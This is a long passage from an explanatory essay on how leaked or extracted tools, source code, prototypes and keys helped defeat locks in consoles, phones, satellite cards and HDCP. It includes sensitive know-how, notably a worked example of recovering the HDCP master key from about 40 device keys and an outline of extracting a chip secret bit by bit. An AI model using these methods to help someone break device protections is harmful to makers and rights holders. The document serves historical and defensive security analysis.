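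Later that month, graf_chokolo read the dongles' master key out of a running console's memory. A similar report on 5 December had been a hoax. Sony had a list of revoked dongle IDs to guard against lost or stolen dongles. But with the master key, anyone could calculate the right answer for any ID, so if Sony blocked one, users could choose another. According to the blog, this gained hackers little in practice, because they already had a working key for an ID that Sony had not blocked.

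Sony could change the PlayStation 3's service mode through firmware updates, a remedy it lacked on the PSP. Firmware 3.55 at first resisted downgrading. According to the instructions for *PS3Jig*, a program that made a PSP imitate the dongle, it works on version 3.55 and earlier, but a console with version 3.56 could not leave service mode again. Sony also had some means of making people update, whereas Nvidia had no comparable way to make miners do so. Anyone who wanted to play *Medal of Honor*, a new game, had to install firmware 3.50 from its disc.

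### Programming files for Qualcomm phones

Qualcomm makes the main chip in many Android phones. The chip's permanent start-up code includes Emergency Download Mode, which is meant for phones whose other software is damaged. In this mode the phone waits for a computer to send it a small program called a "programmer", signed by the phone's maker, over USB. The chip checks the signature and runs the programmer, which can write new software into the phone's storage.

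In *Exploiting Qualcomm EDL Programmers (1)*, Hay and Hadad (2018) listed programmers they had obtained for 33 phone models and had tested the programmers for ten of those models. They didn't know why so many were public, but their best guess was that repair labs had leaked them. Xiaomi itself had posted programmers on its official forums, and XDA Developers reported that OnePlus had also released programmers and that Nokia's had leaked.

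A programmer works on any phone of the model it was made for, and may sometimes work on other models too. Hay and Hadad list the same file fingerprint for the OnePlus X and the Xiaomi Mi 3, which have the same type of Qualcomm chip. They tested the file only on the OnePlus. If it also runs on the Xiaomi, both phones trusted the same signer.

How much a leaked programmer enabled depended on the phone:

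- **Xiaomi Note 5A:** writing to the phone's storage was enough to unlock the bootloader, so the programmer was a sole cause.
- **Google Nexus 6:** the programmer could install an older bootloader with a known flaw, according to Aleph Research's *Google Nexus 6 & 6P EDL triggering through ADB*. The leak was enabling, because an attacker still had to exploit the flaw.
- **Nokia 6:** the programmer had commands for reading and writing memory directly. Hay and Hadad (2018), in *Exploiting Qualcomm EDL Programmers (5)*, used them to defeat secure boot completely, which again makes the leak enabling.

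Including the memory commands was a second mistake after the leak, since a repair centre hardly needs them to restore a phone. Qualcomm blamed customisations by the phone makers. In *Exploiting Qualcomm EDL Programmers (3)*, Hay and Hadad noted that the affected programmers shared the code and guessed that the makers had left a build option switched on. On older phones the programmers also run at the processor's highest privilege level, as Quarkslab confirmed in its work on the Nexus 6P.

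Aleph Research's *Qualcomm EDL Firehose Programmers Peek and Poke Primitives* recommended that makers block leaked programmers with rollback protection, which Qualcomm told the researchers its start-up code supports for these files. A maker that does this must also give its repair centres a newer programmer, and an owner who wants to use the leaked file can refuse the update that blocks it. In a 2026 conference talk, Kozlov and Anufrienko of the security company Kaspersky still listed a maker-signed programmer among the known ways into a Qualcomm chip.

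### iOS 12.4 and the flaw that came back

Apple's mistake in 2019 involved neither a tool nor an exception for engineers. An iPhone normally runs only software that Apple has approved. A jailbreak removes that restriction, often by exploiting a flaw in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Williamson (2019), who spent part of his time with Google's Project Zero security team, found such a flaw and reported it to Apple in March. It had been in Apple's code since at least 2013.

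Apple fixed the flaw in iOS 12.3 on 13 May, and Williamson published a working exploit in July. On 22 July, according to SC Magazine, Apple released iOS 12.4, which undid the fix. A developer known as Pwn20wnd noticed and released a jailbreak on 18 August. Tenable's *Apple iPhone and iPad Devices Vulnerable After Reintroduction of SockPuppet Flaw* describes it as the first public jailbreak in years for a version that Apple was still signing. The jailbreak covered devices with A7 to A11 chips. Apple fixed the flaw again in iOS 12.4.1 on 26 August and, as Sophos reported, thanked Pwn20wnd in the security notice.

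This is a borderline case. The flaw was an ordinary programming bug that took technical skill to find and exploit. But Apple had already fixed it, and the release mistake brought it back at about the time a working exploit became public. The mistake was enabling because it exposed owners who had installed the latest version. Without it, the exploit would have worked only on phones that had not been updated.

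Apple needed eight days after the jailbreak to release the correction. Owners who wanted to keep the jailbreak could stay on iOS 12.4.

### What makes a leaked tool dangerous

| Exception or error | Tied to one device? | Could the maker withdraw it? | Role of leak or error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's ordinary debugging policies | Yes | Little need, because copies did not work elsewhere | None |
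| Microsoft's supplemental policy | No, it worked on any locked device with an older boot manager | Not fully, because old boot managers remained valid | Sole |
| PSP service battery | No, one number opened every PSP-1000 and PSP-2000 | Only in new hardware | Probably none; enabling if a battery leaked |
| PlayStation 3 service dongle | No, the key belonged to the dongle | Yes, on consoles that installed new firmware | Probably enabling |
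| Qualcomm programmers | No, each worked on a whole model | Yes, if the maker used rollback protection and the phone updated | Sole or enabling |
| iOS 12.4 | No, it affected all devices with A7 to A11 chips | Yes, on devices that updated | Enabling (borderline) |

Microsoft's policies come close to a controlled comparison, because Microsoft had signed them all and slipstream had copies both with and without a device ID. Each policy with an ID worked only on the device it named, while the one without an ID unlocked a whole class of products.

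Sony's checks did not tie the tool to a console in this way. The PSP-3000's challenge and the PlayStation 3's dongle key both tested whether the tool was genuine. Sony's PSP service software also checked the serial number of its Memory Stick, according to ConsoleMods Wiki. None of these checks showed that Sony had agreed to unlock that particular console. Outsiders who could imitate a genuine tool could use the imitation on every console that accepted it, and Sony had put the PlayStation 3's master key in the consoles it sold.

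A repair tool also does more damage if it can install old software. Pandora's Battery, the PlayStation 3 dongle and the Nexus 6 programmer all let people install older versions with known weaknesses, so each could undo years of fixes. A tool that installed only the current release would still have repaired most dead devices.

How well a maker can recover depends on which software checks the exception. Sony and Apple could correct the check when it was in updatable software, but the PSP's check was in permanent code. Microsoft could update its boot manager, but that was not enough because the old copies still worked.

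The safest design is for the maker to sign a separate permission for each device, similar to the unique token OpenTitan requires before a chip can enter its repair state. This is less convenient because the maker must review every repair request and decide whether it is legitimate. The device must also refuse any permission that lacks a device ID. Microsoft had built most of this system by 2016, but its older boot managers accepted permissions without an ID on any device.

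## Development units, source code and documents that escaped

A leaked signing key or repair tool gives its holder something the lock accepts. Leaked source code, design notes and prototype devices usually only show how the lock works, so outsiders still have to find a way to defeat it. Atari Games got past Nintendo's lock in the late 1980s after obtaining its source code from a US government office. Satellite television pirates received design notes for DirecTV's newest access card in 2002 but apparently failed to defeat the card.

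### Secret designs and secret keys

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures a complete description of it. Only the key should have to stay secret, because an army can change a key much more easily than a whole system. Engineers still judge security designs by this rule.

Suppose a console's lock relies on a secret design. The console sends each game cartridge a number, and the cartridge has to multiply it by 3, add 4 and send back the result. Every console uses the same rule, so anyone who learns it can make cartridges that work, and the maker cannot change the rule in consoles it has already sold.

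If the maker instead signs each game, a leaked description of the console's check doesn't help anyone else sign one, because the signing key isn't stored in the console or the cartridge.

Many locks fall between these examples. A television access card must contain a secret key to decrypt the broadcast, and the owner has the card. Its designers can publish the encryption method, but they still have to stop the owner from reading the key out of the chip. A leaked description of those defences may help someone extract the key.

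Leaked source code can also expose programming bugs in a lock that relies only on its keys. The PlayStation 3 loader that accepted an overlong list had such a bug, and bugs like it are easier to spot in source code than in the machine code that a console runs. Someone reading the code still has to find a bug they can exploit, and the maker may be able to fix it. A leak matters more for a detector, such as the mining limiter in the driver code that Lapsus$ stole.

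### How Atari copied Nintendo's lockout chip

Nintendo built a lock into the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), its home console of the 1980s, to keep out games it had not approved. The lock also let Nintendo charge licence fees to companies that wanted to sell games for the console, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the court case that followed, *Atari Games Corp. v. Nintendo of Am. Inc*.

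A chip in Nintendo's console and another in each approved cartridge ran a program called 10NES. The cartridge's chip sent a coded stream of signals, and the console would not run the game without them. Nintendo's programmers had chosen the program's instructions arbitrarily so that nobody could guess the signals, which had no meaning outside the lock.

*Atari Games Corp. v. Nintendo of America Inc* (Rader, 1992), a US appeals court opinion, describes how Atari defeated the lock. In 1986 Atari's engineers recorded the signals between the two chips but could not work out the program that produced them. They then dissolved the chips layer by layer with chemicals and examined the memory under a microscope, but still could not read the program well enough to copy it.

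Atari gave up for a while and became a Nintendo licensee in December 1987. Under the license, Nintendo put Atari's games into cartridges and sold the cartridges back to Atari. Nintendo allowed each licensee only five new games a year, and Atari could not license those games for any other home console for two years.

Nintendo had registered its copyright in 10NES, so the US Copyright Office held a copy of the source code. The office would release such a copy to a lawyer who needed it for a lawsuit. In early 1988 Atari's lawyer applied for the code, stating that Nintendo was suing Atari and that Atari would use the copy only in that case. Neither company had yet sued the other. Atari sued Nintendo that December, and Nintendo sued for copyright infringement in November 1989.

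Once Atari's engineers had the source code, they went back to the dissolved chips. They copied out the program by hand as zeros and ones, then used the source code to correct their mistakes. After they understood the program, they wrote their own, called Rabbit. It ran on a different, faster chip, so they had to add pauses to match the timing of Nintendo's signals, and the console accepted Rabbit's signals as Nintendo's.

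The finished chip contained evidence of where Atari's knowledge came from. Nintendo had removed some instructions from the cartridge program in 1987, but Rabbit included equivalents of them. Like Nintendo's chip, Rabbit also shut itself down when it received a faulty message from the console, although a cartridge did not need this feature to unlock the console. Atari replied that it had kept the extra instructions in case future consoles required them, but the court did not accept this explanation.

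### What the source code contributed

Rader's account supports the view that the leak enabled Atari to defeat the lock. Atari had been trying since 1986, using recordings and microscopes, but succeeded only after it obtained the code. The code escaped through an organisation that held it for legal reasons, so the case counts as a leak even though nobody at Nintendo made a mistake.

The code arguably only sped up the work. Atari could already read most of the bits, since it had a transcription to correct. Its engineers could have found their errors by dissolving more chips, copying each one separately and comparing the results, since they would not have misread the same bits every time. But nobody knows how many mistakes they had made or whether they would have kept going, and a few wrong bits can make a program like this useless.

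The lock also had a weakness unrelated to the code. Other unlicensed publishers sold cartridges that sent a voltage spike into the console's lock chip and stopped it from working. This technical attack got them much the same result as Atari.

Nintendo stopped Atari with a court order rather than a better chip. The order barred Atari from using Nintendo's program while the case continued, and the appeals court upheld it in September 1992. Judge Rader held that Atari could lawfully dissolve chips it owned and study their code, but only to understand the ideas in the program. Atari lost that protection for any work based on the copy it had obtained by deception. In 1991 the Copyright Office changed its application form to require lawyers to give more details about a dispute that had not yet reached court.

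This remedy worked because Atari was a large company with an address and products in shops. It would have been little use against anonymous hobbyists. The 10NES program was both the lock's design and its key. Every console used the same program, and Nintendo could not replace it in consoles it had already sold.

### The DirecTV card and its earlier generations

DirecTV, an American satellite broadcaster, sent the same encrypted signal to everyone with a dish. A smart card in the receiver controlled which channels a household could watch. The Register (2001) explains that the card looked like a credit card but was a complete small computer. If pirates could change what was on a card, its user could watch every channel without paying.

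Pirates had broken three generations of cards by 2002. The first generation had no custom decryption circuit, so pirates could make their own cards from ordinary programmable chips. The second generation had one, so pirates needed a genuine card to receive the signal, and they learned to reprogram it.

Unlike Nintendo, DirecTV could send commands to the cards by satellite and could replace them. On a Sunday in January 2001, it used a satellite command to disable large numbers of hacked cards. According to The Register, the company had reportedly been able to do this since November but had waited. Widescreen Review's *DIRECTV To Begin Distribution Of New Generation Access Cards* (2002) reproduces the company's announcement of a fourth generation of cards that April, which DirecTV presented as part of a long-standing plan for "renewable security".

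DirecTV had more than ten million customers and planned to send out over 15 million replacement cards in six months, according to Next TV's *Pirate-Hit DirecTV Swaps Cards Again*. It was also taking over the card technology from its supplier, NDS. A company spokesman said DirecTV's own engineers had done most of the new design. Prosecutors later said the card, known as Period 4, had cost more than $25 million to develop.

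### How the Period 4 documents got out

The handover from NDS led DirecTV to sue the company on 6 September 2002, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Los Angeles Man Indicted For Theft of Trade Secrets* (2003). To prepare the case, DirecTV had given documents about the card to its law firm, Jones Day, in August. DirecTV had previously kept some of this material only in encrypted form, on hard drives at its own secured sites.

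Jones Day hired a document-imaging company to make copies. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. Man Pleads Guilty in Theft of DirecTV Secrets* reports that Igor Serebryany, a 19-year-old student, worked temporarily at the law firm's offices and that his uncle was on the imaging company's staff. The uncle may have brought him in, but the article does not report this. Serebryany took documents about the new card and passed them to people who ran websites for satellite pirates.

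Some of the material appeared on those sites in September and October 2002, including internal design notes and letters between DirecTV and NDS about the card's structure and security features. Next TV's *FBI sacks DirecTV hacker* puts the total at hundreds of documents. The FBI's *Los Angeles Man Arrested for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2003) states that the leaker's only purpose was to help the pirates break the card. That motive is unusual among these cases, in which most people who leaked material wanted money or made a mistake.

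DirecTV protected the documents well while it kept them. Within weeks of leaving its buildings, they reached a temporary worker at a copying company its lawyers had hired. DirecTV had probably never assessed that company as a risk to the card.

### Was the card ever broken?

Evidence from the first year after the leak suggests that pirates had not cracked DirecTV's Period 4 card. When the FBI arrested Serebryany on 2 January 2003, it described Period 4 as the only DirecTV card that pirates had yet to compromise. When he pleaded guilty in April, the Los Angeles Times reported that the hackers who received the documents had apparently been unable to crack it. In September, the U.S. Department of Justice's *L.A. Man Sentenced for Stealing Trade Secrets Pertaining to 'Smart Card' Technology* (2003) still listed only the three earlier generations as broken.

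DirecTV and the prosecutors supplied most of this information, and DirecTV had a commercial reason to call its new card secure. But in a criminal case, both also had a reason to show how much damage the theft had done. The judge sentenced Serebryany to five years of probation, including six months of home detention, and ordered him to pay $146,085 to DirecTV and the law firm. If the leak had forced DirecTV to replace millions of cards, its claimed losses would surely have been far larger.

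Later evidence is thinner. DirecTV's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2004, says that more advanced cards were making the signal more secure, but that people had stolen the signal and might do so again. It does not say whether anyone had broken Period 4. No well-documented break of the card has become public since, so pirates selling hacked cards probably never broke it. A small group could have broken it and kept the method private, but a group selling many hacked cards would have had trouble hiding it, because DirecTV could have bought one.

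### Why the design notes did not suffice

The most likely explanation is that the documents did not contain what the pirates needed. Descriptions of the leaked material mention notes and letters about the card's design, not keys. Knowing how a card stores its keys doesn't reveal the keys. The pirates still had to find a flaw in the card's software or read its memory physically, and the designers could learn from three earlier generations that had been broken.

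The documents may also have been incomplete or out of date. Prosecutors charged Serebryany with distributing some, but not all, of the most sensitive secrets, and design notes written during development can differ from the finished product. Either problem would have reduced the leak's usefulness without eliminating it.

Another possible reason is that DirecTV could send new commands to the cards after the sale. It knew about the leak within months, so pirates could expect any method that relied on a documented weakness to stop working eventually. The arrest may also have discouraged people, but this seems less important, since lawsuits and prosecutions had not protected the earlier cards.

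The leak therefore had no proven role in defeating a lock. It is still a useful comparison with 10NES, because in both cases outsiders had the chips and confidential information about them. Atari received the program that produced the unlocking signals, whereas the satellite pirates seem to have received a description of a card whose keys remained inside it.

### iPhones that never finished production

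Apple's engineers need iPhones they can inspect while running. These "dev-fused" phones have their fuses set for development instead of retail use. Sophos describes them as phones that never completed production or went back to a development state, with many security features switched off. Hackers call them "pre-jailbroken".

The fuses affect which firmware the phone will run. *Demystifying the Secure Enclave Processor* (Mandt, Solnik and Wang, 2016) describes the signed manifest that accompanies Apple's firmware, a file listing properties such as the chip family, the security domain and whether the device is a production model. The phone's start-up code runs the firmware if the signatures are valid and these properties match the fuses. A phone with development fuses can accept software and debugging commands that a retail phone would refuse.

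Workers reportedly smuggled some of these phones out of factories in China, and dealers resold them on a grey market to collectors and security researchers for thousands of dollars each. Buyers also wanted Apple's internal debugging cables, and one type, known as Kanzi, reportedly sold for about $2,000. The cable plugs into the phone's charging socket and gives a computer access to functions meant for Apple's engineers. Mandt and colleagues question why Apple allowed this access through that socket.

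The prices make sense because a buyer might find a previously unknown iPhone flaw, which can be worth millions of dollars, according to Sophos. A researcher who suspects a flaw in a retail phone often sees only that the phone crashed. On a development phone, the researcher can stop the processor, look at its memory and find out why it crashed.

### The Secure Enclave study

The best-known research linked to such phones concerns the Secure Enclave, a separate processor inside the iPhone's main chip that protects fingerprint data and encryption keys. Apple introduced it with the iPhone 5S in 2013. It runs its own operating system, and the main processor cannot read its memory. Apple encrypted the firmware it distributed, so outsiders knew little about it beyond what Apple published.

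Mandt, Solnik and Wang presented a detailed description at the Black Hat security conference in August 2016. Solnik told the audience that people would want to know how the team had obtained the software, but said "you get to ask us next time we talk" (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2019, *The Prototype iPhones That Hackers Use to Research Apple’s Most Sensitive Code*). The team never spoke publicly about its methods again.

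After a months-long investigation, Franceschi-Bicchierai concluded that Solnik and his colleagues had used dev-fused iPhones. According to Sophos, Solnik replied that this account was based only on rumour. The account is still plausible, because the slides reproduce functions from the Secure Enclave's operating system, so the team must have had a readable copy. Apple's firmware files of that period contained two encrypted copies of their own decryption key, one for retail chips and one for development chips, so a development phone would have been a natural tool for decrypting them.

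Other parts of the study did not require a prototype. The team could not see the code in the Secure Enclave's permanent memory that checks the firmware file, so they guessed that Apple had reused it and looked for similar code elsewhere. They found a version in an ordinary iOS program with many of the function names still in it, and an automated comparison showed that it closely matched a copy in the phone's bootloader. They also recognised two of Apple's standard code libraries, one of which Apple publishes as open source.

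### What the study gave attackers

The researchers found that Apple had designed the hardware well but left the software with few of the usual defences. Programs in the Secure Enclave loaded at predictable memory addresses, which makes it easier for an attacker to make a program run the code they want. The software also used a stack cookie, a value placed next to a program's working memory. If an attacker writes past the end of that memory, the cookie changes and the program can detect it. This only works if the attacker can't predict the value, but Apple had used the same four letters, "GARD", everywhere.

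Mandt and colleagues assumed that an attacker using these weaknesses already controlled the kernel of the phone's main operating system, which on a retail iPhone requires at least one other flaw. The attacker would then also need a bug in the Secure Enclave's own programs. The team identified the fingerprint software as a large target but did not demonstrate a successful attack.

They were more worried about the permanent start-up code, which Apple could not update in phones it had sold. The code had only minor defences, and they judged that "one decent bug" there would be enough. They also considered attacking the fuses directly, possibly with a laser, to turn a retail chip into a development one, but they rejected the laser as too expensive and warned that any such attempt would probably destroy the phone.

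A signed manifest could also "demote" a phone from production to development status, a function the researchers called rather dangerous. This is in principle the kind of exception that Microsoft lost control of in 2016. But the manifest also includes the chip's individual ID, which the start-up code compares with the fuses. If Apple always fills in that ID, a leaked manifest should work only on the phone with that chip.

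The study showed attackers how the Secure Enclave is structured, and a prototype phone may have helped the researchers work this out. In 2017 another hacker published the key that decrypts the iPhone 5S's Secure Enclave firmware, which let anyone read the code. Neither the study nor the key unlocked a retail phone or revealed its owner's data, because each phone protects that data with a secret unique to that phone.

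This is a borderline case, since nobody has confirmed that the team used a stolen phone. If it did, the leak sped up research that others were later able to do by different means. Even less is known about private use. Companies that sell phone-unlocking tools to the police had strong reasons to buy development iPhones and to keep what they learned secret. According to Franceschi-Bicchierai, researchers from one such company were at the 2016 talk.

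### Apple's bootloader source code

In February 2018 someone posted on GitHub the source code of iBoot, the bootloader that checks and starts the iPhone's operating system. The code came from iOS 9, released in 2015. Apple effectively confirmed that it was genuine by sending GitHub a copyright notice. GitHub removed the code, but people had already copied it. A junior employee had reportedly taken it from Apple in 2016 and shared it with a few friends interested in jailbreaking, one of whom passed it on.

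Apple responded that the code was old and that the security of its products did not depend on keeping source code secret. The iBoot files, unlike those in Intel's Alder Lake leak, are not known to have included private signing keys. Without those keys, a reader could study and modify iBoot, but a retail iPhone would not run the modified version.

Apple had acted on this principle before the leak. Krstić (2016), Apple's head of security engineering, explained in the talk *Behind the Scenes with iOS Security* that iOS 10 no longer encrypted the kernel, and that Apple had also stopped encrypting iBoot on phones older than the iPhone 5S. Encrypting these files "was no longer adding a lot of value", and removing the encryption made the phones faster. Outsiders could then read the kernel's machine code, though not its source, and Apple expected no loss of security.

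But Krstić's list did not include iBoot on newer phones. Apple apparently still saw some benefit in making that code hard to read, perhaps because a flaw in it is valuable and the permanent start-up code shares parts of it. Secrecy can slow the search for bugs even if the lock does not rely on it.

The harm from the leak is difficult to measure. In September 2019 a hacker known as axi0mX published checkm8, an exploit for a flaw in the permanent start-up code of iPhones from the 4S to the X. The leaked iBoot source could have helped someone look for such a flaw, because iBoot shares USB code with the start-up code. However, Apple had fixed the same bug in iBoot while testing iOS 12 in 2018, and anyone could have found it by comparing the versions before and after the fix. Nobody has shown that the leaked source was necessary for the exploit, and at most it sped up a technical attack.

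### Microsoft's PlayReady posting

In June 2024, a Microsoft engineer accidentally released some of the company's confidential code on a public support forum. The engineer was discussing a crash of the Apple TV app and attached a file to help diagnose it. The file unpacked to about 4 GB and included internal code for PlayReady, Microsoft's system for stopping people from copying streamed films. Adam Gowdiak, a Polish security researcher, noticed the file and reported that his company could build a working PlayReady library from it. Microsoft removed the post, but the file remained available for some time.

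PlayReady's stronger versions keep the keys in a protected part of the device's hardware, as the Secure Enclave does. On many Windows PCs, however, PlayReady runs as ordinary software on a machine its owner fully controls. It still has to use secret keys there, so Microsoft hides them with WarBird, a tool that scrambles the program to make it hard to follow. The posted file also contained parts of WarBird.

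The software version of PlayReady uses standard encryption and proper keys, but those keys are safe only while the owner can't understand the program that handles them. That makes the scrambling method part of the secret, so this version fails Kerckhoffs's test. A leak of the code is much more serious for this design than for iBoot.

Even so, the posting probably changed little. Earlier that year, Gowdiak had announced that he could extract the keys to films from the software version by attacking the scrambled program. Streaming services had long treated that version as weak, and many reserved their highest-quality video for devices with hardware protection. No public evidence links a later break to the posted file, so at most it sped up later attacks.

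Microsoft can also scramble PlayReady differently in the next Windows update, and film services can refuse to send films to PCs that have not installed it. They can do this because a PC must get a new key from the service each time someone starts a film. Nintendo's console ran games without needing permission from an outside service, so a cartridge with Atari's chip would keep working as long as the console did.

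## Device keys and master keys: leaked, or extracted by attack?

Source code normally stays with a maker and its partners, so if it appears online, somebody there probably released it. Every device sold contains a key, however, so a key that appears online may have leaked from a factory, or an owner may have extracted it from a device. News reports tend to call both a leak.

Lock designers need to know whether a key was leaked or extracted, because a stronger chip would stop only extraction and stricter factory procedures would stop only leaks. But it is often hard to tell which happened. The master key for HDCP, a system that protects video on its way to a screen, appeared online in 2010, and the people responsible took fourteen years to explain where they had got it.

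### How HDCP devices agree on a key

HDCP (High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection) encrypts the video on the cable between a player and a screen. Before a player sends its highest-resolution video, it checks that the device at the other end has a licensed key, issued by an Intel subsidiary. This check is meant to keep out unlicensed recorders.

*A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*, by Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, reports that HDCP's designers wanted it to need fewer than 10,000 logic gates, a very small circuit. The designers therefore invented their own method instead of using an established one, and the part that creates a shared key needs only addition.

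The master key is a square table of secret numbers. The real one has 40 rows and 40 columns, but four of each are enough to show the method:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Row 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Row 4 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 7 |

The issuer assigns two rows to each device. The row numbers are public. The device's private key is the sum of the two rows, column by column. A player with rows 1 and 2 gets the private key (4, 6, 6, 8), and a television with rows 1 and 3 gets (7, 3, 5, 5).

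When someone connects the player to the television, the devices exchange row numbers. The television has rows 1 and 3, so the player adds the first and third numbers of its private key: 4 + 6 = 10. The television adds the first and second numbers of its key: 7 + 3 = 10. Both devices now have the number 10, which never crossed the cable, and can use it to encrypt the video. Someone monitoring the cable sees the row numbers but has neither private key.

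The sums always match because both devices add up the same four cells of the table. This small table is symmetrical, so rows and columns are interchangeable. In the real scheme, each player adds up 20 of the 40 rows, each screen adds up 20 of the 40 columns, and the numbers are 56 bits long.

### Why about 40 device keys reveal the master key

Anyone with enough private keys can undo the addition. Suppose that someone has the keys of four devices:

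| Device | Rows | Private key |
|---|---|---|
| A (the player) | 1 and 2 | (4, 6, 6, 8) |
| B (the television) | 1 and 3 | (7, 3, 5, 5) |
| C | 2 and 3 | (5, 7, 3, 9) |
| D | 1 and 4 | (5, 7, 7, 9) |

Adding A and B gives row 1 twice, plus rows 2 and 3. Subtracting C removes rows 2 and 3 and leaves (6, 2, 8, 4), so row 1 must be (3, 1, 4, 2). Subtracting row 1 from A, B and D then gives the other three rows.

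That person now has the whole table and can make keys the issuer never sold. For example, a forged device with rows 3 and 4 would have the private key (6, 8, 4, 10). If it connects to the player, both calculate 14, and the player accepts it as licensed.

The four keys have to be independent. If the devices had rows 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 1 and 3, and 2 and 4, the last key would provide no new information, because the first two keys have the same total as the other two. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, made this mistake in the worked example he first published in Princeton CITP's *Making and Breaking HDCP Handshakes*, and corrected it after a reader noticed.

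In 2001, Crosby and colleagues proved that the weakness would affect any system that agreed on keys in this way, however the issuer chose the numbers. With 40 independent key pairs (row numbers plus private key), a desktop computer could recover the master key in seconds. A random set of 40 pairs is independent about 30% of the time, but a random set of 44 contains 40 independent pairs 94% of the time, and a set of 50 almost always does. Devices reveal their row numbers to anyone who connects to them, so an attacker could check a set for independence before trying to extract any private keys.

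The issuer could put a misused key on a revocation list, but someone with the master key could make another. Crosby and colleagues considered having the issuer sign each device's row numbers. That would have prevented completely new keys, but a forger could still have copied any licensed device. They advised abandoning the scheme.

An attacker could get 40 keys by taking apart devices or software players, or could buy the keys. According to the licence agreement, manufacturers could buy 10,000 key pairs for $16,000, so one order contained far more than anyone needed to calculate the master key. In the comments below Felten's article, readers soon suggested that one "inside man" at one licensed company could do it. Another reader pointed out that such a person could use the real keys to calculate new ones and publish those, so nobody could trace the source.

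### The 2010 posting and Intel's reply

In September 2010, someone anonymously posted a 40-by-40 table of numbers on the text-sharing site Pastebin, with instructions for making keys from it. Three days later, Intel confirmed that the table was the HDCP master key.

Nobody outside the group responsible knew whether the HDCP master key had been leaked or cracked, and Intel said it was investigating. Journalists were inconsistent. Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak* has "leak" in the headline and "cracking" in the line below it, while Schneier used the title *Master HDCP Key Cracked*.

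Intel told Dark Reading that it did not think anyone could use the key in software alone and that it would take legal action against unlicensed devices. Felten expected consumers to notice little difference. He argued in Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* that HDCP no longer provided any security, but that large manufacturers would keep buying licences because HDCP's main function was to shape the electronics market. At 28C3, a hacker conference in December 2011, a speaker presented an open-source hardware design that used the master key for a purpose other than copying films, partly to avoid the legal risk.

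### What the 2024 talk revealed

In December 2024, two hackers known as segher and Wanda told the story at the same annual conference. The abstract of their talk, 38C3's *The master key* (2024), says the group derived the key from "various public sources" and "cheapish hardware". segher had also worked out the PlayStation 3's private keys, according to the speaker profile *segher*.

The slides for *The Master Key* (segher and Wanda, 2024) describe how the work began with a manufacturer's firmware update that contained an HDCP key pair. More updates brought the total to seven, eight or nine, far short of the 40 needed. The group considered buying Mac laptops, but could not easily get the keys out of them.

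Wanda had meanwhile been studying Nvidia graphics chips for an open-source driver project. Each card stored its own HDCP key in encrypted form, and a security processor in the graphics chip decrypted it with a secret that was the same in every chip. Ordinary programs could not read the processor's secrets, but they could combine a secret with other values and try the result as a signature. Whether the signature worked revealed one bit of the secret. The hackers repeated this until they had the whole secret, which decrypted the HDCP key of any card with that chip. Nvidia had already fixed the flaws in its next generation, so the method worked only on a few older products.

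bushing, who had also worked on the PlayStation 3, then bought about 45 of these cards from the online shop Newegg. When the group returned them, Newegg refunded the current price, which had gone up, so they made a profit.

Because every device has exactly 20 rows, many slightly different tables produce working keys, and nobody can tell from device keys alone which table is the issuer's. segher filled in the undetermined parts with random numbers to hide which cards the group had used, so the posted table almost certainly differed from Intel's. If Intel compared the two, it could have seen that the posted table was not simply a copy of its file, but it could not have ruled out that an insider at a licensed manufacturer had calculated it.

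The group offered the key to WikiLeaks. After WikiLeaks declined, the group posted it anonymously. Even the people who extracted the key called its publication a leak, titling this part of their slides "Leaking it".

The people who did the work wrote this account, but it is detailed, and anyone with one of the old cards can test the main step. By this account, the HDCP case was a technical attack. Manufacturers did make an error by putting key pairs into public firmware updates, and those updates started the project. However, by Crosby and colleagues' figures, 45 random key pairs would be enough about 95% of the time. If every card produced a usable key, the cards alone would probably have been enough, so the updates at most sped up the work.

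### PlayStation 3: a leak from the hackers

A group of hackers leaked the PlayStation 3's key for LV0, an early stage of the console's start-up software. After fail0verflow's work on the signatures, Sony released firmware 3.60, which closed most of the known holes. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Sony PS3 hacked again*, owners who wanted to run their own software then had to stay on older firmware and give up Sony's online network.

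A group called the Three Musketeers found the PlayStation 3's LV0 decryption key and kept it private. The key then reached a group in China, which planned to sell custom firmware called BlueDiskCFW. In October 2012, the Three Musketeers published the key to stop others from profiting from their work, and a free custom firmware appeared within 24 hours. Owano (2012), in *PlayStation 3 hack is decryption jolt for Sony*, quotes their statement that without the leak, the key "would never have seen the light of day".

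The hackers behind the PSP's service battery had lost control of their tool in much the same way. In both cases, someone had already defeated the maker's protection, and the leak only affected when the public got the material. The Three Musketeers did not explain how they had found the key. They probably extracted it from a console, since every console needs a way to decrypt its start-up software, and nothing suggests that they had help from inside Sony.

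With the key, people could easily decrypt Sony's future system updates. Nate Lawson of the security firm Root Labs expected Sony to rely on making the updates hard to understand, which would slow hackers down but not stop them. People close to Sony told the BBC they were not convinced that this hack was worse than earlier ones.

### PlayStation 5: keys of unknown origin

Hackers had obtained secret PlayStation 5 keys long before the publication of 31 December 2025. According to Video Games Chronicle's *Hacking group claims to have hit a major PS5 milestone*, fail0verflow announced in November 2021 that it had all of the console's symmetric root keys and that people could get them "from software". A symmetric key both encrypts and decrypts. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2022) explains that these keys only keep the firmware confidential. Someone who has them can read the firmware, but Sony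 uses separate signatures to show that it is genuine.

The material published in 2025 consisted of keys for the console's permanent start-up code and "keyseeds", values from which other keys are derived. Notebookcheck's *Sony faces an unfixable PS5 vulnerability as BootROM keys are dumped* reports that the complete list was on a wiki for PlayStation 5 developers. It is unclear how much of this material fail0verflow already had in 2021.

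Much of the press coverage relied on one blog post, The CyberSec Guru's *PS5 ROM Keys Leaked* (2026), which claims that the keys let someone sign their own bootloader and have the console accept it. This is probably wrong, because a console does not need to contain the signing key. Keys from the chip should decrypt the bootloader but not sign a new one, unless Sony made a mistake like AMD's and checked the bootloader with a shared secret. If they were signing keys, they must have come from Sony or one of its partners, or from another mistake in Sony's signatures. The post gives no example of a bootloader signed with them.

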